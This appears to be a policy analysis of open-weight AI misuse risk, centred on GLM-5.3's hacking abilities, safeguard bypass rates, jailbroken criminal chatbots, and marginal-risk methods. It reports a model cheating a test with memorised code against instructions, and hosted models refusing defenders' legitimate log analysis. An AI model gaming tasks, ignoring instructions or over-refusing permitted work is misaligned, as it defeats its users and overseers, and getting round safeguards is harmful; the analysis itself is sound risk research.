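Open models may be slightly closer to closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

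### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios, and now considered it so good at hacking that the safety controls needed more work. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who could not recall any Chinese lab other than Z.ai publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying an open release. The article also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: training the model to reject malicious tasks, and systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

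The two-week delay also left little time to fix software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Two weeks may be enough to warn the projects' maintainers, but it is unlikely to be enough for them to write and test fixes and for users to install them.

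After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under a license that lets almost anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organizations must register before using the models that are best at hacking.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Given six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

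Two governments' testers got ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 similar to those from its developer, which might be expected to flatter its own model. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. A model submits attack code, and a grading program runs the code to measure what it achieves. Code earns the maximum of 16 points if it makes V8 run whatever the attacker wants, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution.

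| Model | Tester | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Z.ai | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About 9.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 3.4 |

CAISI's figure is higher partly because it kept the model's best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute gave it one attempt. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws, at an average cost of about $17 per task. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had done so on 21, though that total combines two versions of the test and so includes more attempts.

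The Japanese testers' first run badly underestimated GLM-5.3. The model averaged 0.61 points, well below its predecessor, because in 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted anything for grading. After the testers changed three settings that control how the model sees and uses its earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34. Attackers can adjust a downloaded model's settings in the same way, so a high score is much stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

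The high scores have limits too. ExploitBench runs V8 without the other protections of a real browser. The flaws are also public, so attacks on them may have been in the model's training data. In a separate test, the security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It repeatedly did so even when Irregular told it not to.

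A good memory helps more with attacking old flaws than with finding new ones. People who are slow to install updates are still at risk, because an attacker can break into an unpatched computer through a well-known flaw.

Irregular also gave the model 13 simulated attacks that require many connected steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

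### Anthropic's warning about a competitor

Anthropic published the most alarming assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). It found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

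Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as reckless. That is a reason to check which of its findings other testers support.

Evaluations by CAISI, the Japanese institute and Irregular clearly support the finding that GLM-5.3 can build serious attacks. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and the other two found large improvements over earlier open models. But GLM-5.3 is probably weaker than Mythos Preview. It scores five points lower on Epoch's index, which is about the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

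It is also credible that the safeguards are weak, since Irregular got no refusals in its simulated attacks. In earlier tests, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help build attacks, but that it might resist attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models.

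The comparison with Claude deserves the most caution because Anthropic chose the tricks and tested its own product, and none of these other testers repeated the comparison. Criminals have repeatedly tricked Claude into helping with real break-ins. Claude's newer filters may well be better, but a perfect score in one company's test does not mean that they always work.

A skilled attacker can remove the refusals altogether, so the exact bypass rate matters little to them. The rate is more useful for judging how much trouble the refusals would give a lazy or inexperienced attacker, which is very little for GLM-5.3.

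### An attack on Firefox for $1,000

Epoch AI's experiment was more realistic than ExploitBench because it used a complete browser, Firefox. Firefox's code is public, so when its developers fix a security flaw, anyone can read the fix before Mozilla sends the update to users. An attacker who works out the flaw from the fix can attack everyone who is still waiting for the update.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes of this kind, and the model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. One attack was a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it, without the victim downloading or approving anything.

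A criminal using such an attack would still have to lure people to the website before their browsers updated. But $1,000 is small next to the ransoms extortionists demand, and each new set of published fixes gives them another chance. A closed model might do the same work, but its operator could notice a customer who kept turning Firefox fixes into attacks.

### Lambert's argument

In April, Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people had also called GPT-2 and GPT-4 too dangerous to release openly, in 2019 and 2023, and that both scares had passed. He accepted that hacking was a more concrete danger, but guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 advanced chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which would stop most people from running it.

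That guess has not held up well for the models that followed. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth of Lambert's figure. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large AI server, and many criminal groups could afford to rent one.

In October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert went further. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos "by all measures", and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. He thought the people warning about open models had made a falsifiable prediction that was on its way to being proved wrong.

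A wave of serious flaws followed, which some people called Black October. They included holes in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, and in GitLab, where companies keep their code. Lambert (2026) returned to the question on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He thought "fine" had perhaps been the wrong word for a period of expensive, hurried repairs, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He still thought that finding a flaw was only one step toward doing harm, and used the Firefox attack as an example.

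Black October is poor evidence against Lambert's original view. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used closed models from OpenAI and Google. The researchers reported the flaws so that PHP's developers could fix them. Installing so many updates is unpleasant, but fixing the flaws makes software safer.

### What the two sides predicted

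Lambert's October 30 post quotes several of the warnings he meant, all from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to have new flaws to exploit in nearly all software, and wrote that "it would be chaos".

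None of these quotations includes a date or a threshold for how much damage would count. Anthropic's "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. Lambert was right that Wiblin's statement sounds like a prediction of something nobody could miss, but it was about Mythos in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos in Project Glasswing for almost five months and had found thousands of serious flaws. If the world coped with GLM-5.3 in September partly because of that work, it might not have coped with Mythos in April.

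Warnings about the open models themselves were more modest. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers worried GLM-5.2 would make hacking cheaper and easier to get into. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned about open models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with these models.

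Saxe's prediction in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is the easiest to check. He expected criminals to run teams of hacking agents on private machines, with the agents doing most of each break-in and a person checking on them occasionally. The attacker in Taiwan whom Acronis exposed in November worked in much this way, though commercial models had helped build the system. The case fits Saxe's prediction better than it fits the predictions of disaster.

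### What a quiet month can tell us

The sooner someone expected a disaster, the more a month without one should lower their confidence in the warnings. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the warnings are right, and that if they are, there is a 50% chance of a visible disaster in the first month. After a month without one, their confidence in the warnings should fall to about 33%. If they had expected only a 10% chance of disaster in that month, it should fall to about 47%.

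Past cases suggest that the delay before attacks come to light varies a great deal. WannaCry spread around the world a month after the Shadow Brokers published the hacking tool behind it, so an attack that copies itself from machine to machine can appear quickly. Anthropic found the hacker who used Claude against Vietnamese telephone companies only after a nine-month campaign, even though it had the logs. Even attacks that are easy to notice can be slow to appear. Five days after PHP released fixes for its flaws, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation.

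Lambert's evidence is therefore strongest against the most dramatic warnings. If hackers had shut down hospitals and banks across a continent in September, everyone would know, whichever model they had used. His evidence is much weaker against warnings about theft and spying, which may take months to discover.

Attacks are also hard to attribute to a model, because victims seldom learn which one an intruder used. The number of attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3 could stay near zero even if criminals used it every day.

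The available reports of AI-driven attacks don't always name the model used. The Japanese institute mentions that attackers have installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers, but the account in 日本時事新聞 doesn't name them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, also names no model when it mentions what appears to be the July attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai had not published GLM-5.3's weights by then, so the attackers can't have been running a downloaded copy of it.

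Lambert's test also used a model somewhat weaker than the one people had feared. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, but its weights have been public only since November. Evidence on whether openly releasing that much hacking ability leads to disaster will have to come from 2027.

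## Can misuse of closed and open models be compared?

Published cases of AI misuse probably involve closed models more often than open ones, partly because nobody keeps logs of what criminals do with a downloaded model. A fair comparison would have to correct for this and for how much people use each kind of model, how bad the harm is, and what offenders would have done without their preferred tool. Most of the numbers needed don't exist, so nobody can give reliable totals for closed and open models. For a few harms, though, the evidence is good enough to tell which kind offenders mostly use.

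### Correcting for detection

Let R_c be the number of published reports of misuse of closed models, and d_c the share of such misuse that becomes public. R_o and d_o are the same figures for open models. The true totals are then

closed misuse = R_c / d_c

open misuse = R_o / d_o

In an invented example, researchers find 90 reports of closed-model misuse and 10 of open-model misuse. Half of all closed-model misuse becomes public, but only 5% of open-model misuse does. The true totals are therefore 90 / 0.5 = 180 cases for closed models and 10 / 0.05 = 200 for open ones. Open models account for slightly more misuse, even though closed models have nine times as many reports.

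Closed misuse is larger only if R_c / d_c is greater than R_o / d_o, which is the same as

d_c / d_o < R_c / R_o

With 90 closed reports and 10 open ones, the right-hand side is 9, so closed misuse is larger only if a closed case is less than nine times as likely to become public as an open one. In the example it is ten times as likely, so open misuse is larger. If 10% of open cases became public instead of 5%, the open total would fall to 100, well below the closed total.

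Nobody has measured either rate. A case is counted only if somebody notices the harm, realizes that AI was involved, identifies the model and tells the public. If each step succeeded half the time, the public would hear about roughly 6% of cases, so the invented 5% is not far-fetched. A company that hosts a closed model can sometimes take all four steps itself. With open models, investigators usually need a lucky find, such as a model's name left in a piece of malware.

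A low detection rate also increases the effect of mistaken reports on the estimate. At 5%, each open-model report represents 20 cases. If one of the ten reports turned out to describe a research prototype, as the PromptLock report did, the estimate would fall from 200 to 180. A mistaken report about a closed model would change the closed-model estimate by only two.

The result also depends on what researchers count. Comparing Anthropic's 832 banned hacking accounts with the two confirmed attacks that used open-weight models gives a threshold of 416, which would make it look almost certain that closed models are misused more. But this compares accounts with attacks. Comparing five of the best-documented hacking campaigns that used closed models with the same two attacks gives a threshold of 2.5, which the detection gap could easily exceed.

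### Use, severity and substitution

Suppose people send closed models nine requests for every one they send to open models. With the invented totals of 180 misuse cases for closed models and 200 for open ones, misuse per request would be ten times as high for open models. This rate is useful for comparing misuse relative to usage, but it doesn't identify the main source of misuse, because a popular model with a low rate can still account for most cases.

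Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to separate the two questions, borrowed from the study of disease. They estimate the number of harms and the number of opportunities for harm, then compare the trends. One test covered conversations in which Americans sought help from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about a third. These are rough estimates that rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT.

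The method worked much less well for crime because, as Mengesha and colleagues put it, "attackers declare nothing", and failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The method also assumes that reporting biases stay about the same from year to year and so cancel out. They would not cancel out in a comparison of closed and open models, because the bias is different for each. Total use of open models is also unknown, since one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

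Severity can matter more than either count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one kind of model leads to 10,000 frauds a year that cost $1,000 each, or $10 million total. The other kind creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion, or $100 million a year on average. The rare attack is ten times as costly on average, but three years of records would have a 97% chance of containing no such attack. Counts of past cases are therefore poor evidence about catastrophes, and tests of what the models can do are more useful. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as images of child abuse.

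A count of cases also doesn't show what offenders would have used if their first choice had been unavailable. Suppose 80% of the people behind the 180 closed cases could have done the same harm with an open model. Keeping all 180 cases' offenders off closed models would then have prevented only 36 cases. If half of the people behind the 200 open cases could have done the same harm with a closed model, withholding open models would have prevented 100.

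*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on switching from a study of criminal chatbots that people sold or gave away in 2023. When OpenAI retired two old models on January 4, 2024, three of the chatbots stopped working and were still unavailable in March. Their sellers could have moved to other models but apparently didn't. Their customers may have been more willing to switch. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes experienced forum users who taught newcomers to build their own replacements for paid criminal chatbots from uncensored open models, and shared scripts for this.

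### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method for dealing with substitution. This six-step method estimates the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models and older tools. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent.

1. Describe the threat, including who the offenders are and what resources they have. Here they are mostly individuals or online groups who make pictures of public figures or people they know.
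2. Work out how much risk there would be without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot based on older AI techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. List the existing defenses. Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can retrain an open model to depict a particular person, and then people with no skill can use it. They can also get around its guardrails easily. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real cases of harm.
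5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Recalling the models is not feasible, since many of them run on a phone or laptop. Cracking down on models tailored to make these images is more practical.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Models already in circulation will remain available for misuse, and offenders can share pictures through private channels that no platform moderates.

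Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for this harm. Later evidence mostly supports that conclusion, including the Oxford count of nearly 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people. But the Grok scandal weakens part of the comparison in step 4, because open models add less risk when a closed model will already undress strangers in images on request. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are always safer.

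They reached the opposite conclusion about automated tools for finding software flaws, judging the marginal risk to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. This assessment was reasonable in February 2024, but relying on it would be a mistake now that GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into attacks on a browser.

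Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had added to the danger, though this didn't make them wrong.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the lead authors, gave an update in Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* in October 2024. He considered the evidence of marginal risk very strong for child sexual abuse material and intimate images, and weaker for voice-cloning scams. For biological weapons, studies until then had generally found that models gave no significant advantage over a search engine. He added that the marginal risk from hacking depends on the attacker, since a government may be able to build whatever an open release would give it.

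### When each release adds only a little

Assessing the marginal risk of one release after another can be misleading. Suppose every new open model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it came out. Each developer can truthfully call that a small increase, but after 15 releases the risk has more than doubled.

Many small additions of risk could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous model without any one step looking reckless. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) compares this to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

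A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, the set of existing tools to which its developer compares it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include other AI systems, and if so whose. If companies may also count the models they expect their competitors to release, each can justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless too. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies do not all use the same baseline, so two developers could assess equally dangerous models and report very different marginal risks.

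The problem is worse for open weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open release only against earlier open releases. An open model permanently raises the baseline for later releases, whereas the baseline drops again if a developer withdraws a closed model.

Keeping the baseline fixed would partly solve this problem. If developers compared all 15 models with the tools that existed before any of them, the last comparison would show the full increase. Regulators could also set a limit on total risk that no release may exceed, however little it adds.

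These criticisms apply mainly to decisions about future releases. To work out whether a particular leak or release caused extra harm, it is still right to ask what offenders could have done without it. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that even a good comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because people may later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

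### What the incident databases record

We found no published count of misuse cases that separates closed models from open ones. The large AI incident databases can't easily provide one because they were designed to record all kinds of harm and rely mostly on news stories.

The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined it with two other databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. These incidents include accidents and discrimination as well as misuse.

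Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident according to written rules. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's. The four labels cover the type of risk, who was harmed, where the harm arose (in the system itself, in its use or in society at large), and which organization provided or deployed the system, but not whether the model was open or closed.

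A researcher could try to separate open from closed models by looking up each provider, but OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have all offered both kinds. The coding rules also don't treat a private user as a deployer, so if someone makes abuse images at home with a downloaded model, the record might name the model's developer or nobody at all. An ongoing episode counts as one incident, so Grok's millions of images could be counted the same as a single fake picture.

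Other gaps would remain even with better labels.

- Many records involve companies that a study of AI developers would not cover. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database and linked only 320 of them to the 47 AI vendors it studied.
- The companies involved seldom report incidents themselves. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with companies' securities filings.
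- News coverage favors dramatic events reported in English, according to Mengesha and colleagues. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also lists reporting bias among the main limits of research based on these databases.
- One entry can stand for a single victim or for thousands. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbot conversations about self-harm, 12 entries from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries that summarized a wider problem.

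The study by Lin and colleagues comes closest to separating misuse of closed models from misuse of open ones. They tried to identify the models behind 14 criminal chatbots advertised on underground forums and marketplaces.

| What the researchers learned | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Used an OpenAI model | BadGPT, XXXGPT, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT |
| Showed signs of using an OpenAI model | DarkGPT, EscapeGPT |
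| Showed signs of using an open model | FreedomGPT |
| Relied on prompts written to get around safeguards | CodeGPT, MakerGPT |
| Could not obtain a copy | FraudGPT, WormGPT, DarkBERT, DarkBARD, BLACKHATGPT |

Six of the chatbots ran on closed models and one ran on an open model, but the researchers could not obtain five others. If all five ran on open models, the count would be six each. That is possible, since the seller of WormGPT said he used an open model, though sellers often lie.

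Readers could also mistake the study's label "uncensored" for "open". Lin and colleagues applied it to the models behind five of these chatbots, but only FreedomGPT showed signs of using an open model. The other four used or seemed to use OpenAI models that lacked strict filters or that the sellers had jailbroken.

The study also covers 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where people build chatbots on top of existing models. The chatbots used four closed models and one open model. But users could choose only from the models the sites offered, so this is weak evidence of what criminals prefer. The study also couldn't detect anyone who ran a model at home, and its data come from 2023, when open models were much weaker.

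*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a later study by some of the same researchers, started from the open models instead. It identified 543 underlying models in 188 web applications, of which 173 were uncensored open models. The other 370 can't all be counted as closed, because they would include any open models with their safeguards intact. Many of the applications offered erotic role play, which is often legal, so these figures are not a count of crimes.

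### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. The case involved AI, but it is very hard to attribute to a closed or an open model.

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. The company replaced his or her computer, but the hackers had already learned about Binance's developers. By September, they had lured another engineer into a fake job interview and given him a test assignment containing malicious code. They used his machine to replace legitimate tools with malicious ones, and by October 29 they had reached the systems that control the exchange's wallets. Binance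 and other platforms later froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' methods. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the hackers used one of the company's internal AI tools. Greig's summary does not name the model behind the tool or explain how the hackers used it.

How to classify the theft depends on those missing details, though none of the possibilities required anyone to break into an AI lab. If the tool ran on a hosted closed model, the hackers misused Binance's access to it, much as other criminals have used stolen keys. If it ran on an open model on Binance's servers, the hackers misused an open-weight model, but publishing the weights may have made no difference, because they took over a copy that Binance had installed. If the hackers wanted only the tool's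 access to other systems, the model may have done nothing harmful, in which case a strict count of AI misuse would exclude the theft.

The AI tool may also not have mattered much. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps required no AI. Greig notes that the tactics resemble those of dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. The hackers might well have found another way to the wallets.

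Putting the whole $6.3 billion theft under "closed" or "open" would be a guess. That guess would barely affect a count of cases, but it could decide a comparison based on money, because the theft could outweigh thousands of ordinary frauds. It would be better to list the theft separately and give the totals with and without it.

### Which route the evidence favors

It makes more sense to compare closed and open models one harm at a time. In the table below, "breach" includes stolen keys and other unauthorized access, and "ordinary account" includes accounts opened under false names. The last column is a judgment about which route accounts for most of the misuse, allowing for how easily each kind of misuse is detected.

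| Harm | Breach | Ordinary account | Open weights | Route favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of child sexual abuse | A leaked image model may have contributed | Grok and some chatbot websites | Main tool on offenders' forums | Open weights, strongly |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Microsoft's case about stolen keys | Up to millions of Grok images in 11 days | Thousands of models that imitate real people | Unclear, with heavy use of both accounts and open weights |
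| Criminal hacking and extortion | Some attacks on stolen keys | Many detailed cases | One well-documented campaign | Ordinary accounts, weakly |
| Espionage | No known case, but a secret theft could stay hidden | Chinese and Russian campaigns | LameHug | Ordinary accounts, weakly |
| Fraud | No known large case | Fake dating apps and romance scams | Criminal chatbots, with few victims traced | Ordinary accounts, very weakly |
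| Propaganda | No known case | Many campaigns, most with few readers | Occasional mentions of local models | Ordinary accounts, weakly |
| Biological weapons | No known case | Attempts that filters partly blocked | Tests only | None |

The first judgment is well supported because the Internet Watch Foundation looks for the images regardless of which tool made them, and has also seen offenders explain why they avoid hosted models. Grok generated a very large number of adult images in a short time, but nobody knows how many images people make privately with the custom models.

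There is some reason besides the number of reports to think that criminals favor closed models for hacking. Closed models have usually been more capable, and the attacker Acronis exposed tried commercial models before turning to open ones. But a few more cases like that one could change that judgment, especially now that the best open models are only months behind. Fraud gets the weakest rating because a convincing message carries no sign of which model wrote it.

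The table does not show whether closed or open models pose the greater risk for biological weapons, because no known biological attack has involved AI. A tally of incidents is least useful here because one successful attack could kill more people than all the other misuse in the table. Tests of the models are more informative. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Those safeguards would not hold on an equally capable open model.

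## What follows for decisions about releasing weights?

Whether a developer should publish a new model's weights depends on what harm people could do only with those weights, and on who would go without a useful tool if the developer kept them private. Knowing which models offenders mostly use today does not settle that decision. Supporters of open release have good arguments about the people who would go without, but most of these are reasons to have some capable open models, not to publish every new model immediately.

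### Models that defenders control

After the July break-in, hosted models refused to analyze the attack logs, so Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face, this also meant that the stolen credentials referenced in the logs never had to leave its systems. The staff advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SC Media quotes Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs, who had kept using Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refused legitimate work on attack code.

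A closed developer could solve part of this problem by approving defenders in advance and relaxing its filters for them, as Anthropic did for its Glasswing partners. But a company that never applied can't wait for approval while an intruder is in its network, and even an approved company's credentials would still leave its own machines.

GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's staff, however, even though it was months behind the leading closed models. The episode is therefore a strong argument for having a good open model available, but a weaker one for releasing a model that is better at hacking than any already public. That could change if attackers start using models whose work older models can't make sense of. Hugging Face's staff also wrote that their experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

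Defenders who rely on a closed-weight model can also lose access to it suddenly. The June 12 export-control order required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated June 30, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It could happen again, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

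Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI or Google during those weeks, so competition among closed developers gives some protection. A downloaded model gives more, because no order to the developer can stop it from running. But open models can be single points of failure too. Z.AI and the consultancy Concordia AI point out in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if many products rely on the same few open models, those products share the models' flaws.

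Ben Brooks makes the broadest argument about dependence in an essay for AI Frontiers (Brooks, 2025). Brooks is a Harvard fellow who used to run public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a handful of companies. He would permit open release by default and restrict it only when a model poses an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures can't reduce.

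Brooks supported this rule by claiming that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That was a defensible reading of the evidence in August 2025, but it is out of date now that anyone can download a model that builds browser attacks. The rule could still be right, but it would restrict more models today than he expected.

### What nobody can take back

A developer can't undo a release and may learn something by waiting, so waiting has some value even when the release is probably safe.

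Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 5% chance that a model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $20 billion of damage if the weights were public. The expected loss from release is then $1 billion. Suppose also that openness is worth $200 million a month, and that two months of hosted use would have a 50% chance of revealing the ability if it exists. Waiting those two months is worthwhile because it saves about $500 million on average and costs $400 million. Waiting another two months without learning anything more would cost a further $400 million and would not reduce the expected loss.

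Delaying the release of weights is useful only while the developer is learning or defenders are fixing flaws. There is good evidence that defenders use the time. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws before Z.AI published a model with similar capabilities.

One company acting alone can't gain much time by delaying a release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and her colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, observe that one developer can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The delay lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model, which might take several months if the company has the best open model, but might take no time at all if it is only catching up.

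In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that anyone should fight for restrictions in advance. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He expects them to ban open models after the first serious AI-assisted attacks, which he thinks will be bad but survivable. Closed models are also about six months ahead of open ones, so their developers would have time to warn everyone.

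This is a sensible argument about political effort, but it gives too little weight to the fact that a release can't be undone. A ban after the first attack would stop the next release but wouldn't remove the copies people already have. That may be tolerable for hacking, since defenders can patch the flaws attackers use, but it is less so for biological weapons. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to warn people before a very large one becomes possible.

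### A price in lives

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than making the models available only behind good safeguards.

Almost all of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt counts about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the rise would have to be about 0.33% or the pandemics worse than COVID-19, and he does think the worst cases account for much of the total. Even at 0.33%, there would be a 97% chance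 of no such pandemic in ten years, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

The estimate is rough, as Greenblatt says, and it depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to commit mass murder. If it is about right, the damage comes to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year by his calculation, which values each life at $1 million to $10 million. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing weights are that large.

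Greenblatt nevertheless would not campaign against releasing such models, because he thinks there is a roughly 30% chance of AI systems taking over from humans and that open models help outside researchers work on preventing this. He would not campaign for their release either, describing it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. One commenter replied that safety researchers mostly worked with small open models and had hardly used the largest ones. If that is still true, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the most dangerous ones private.

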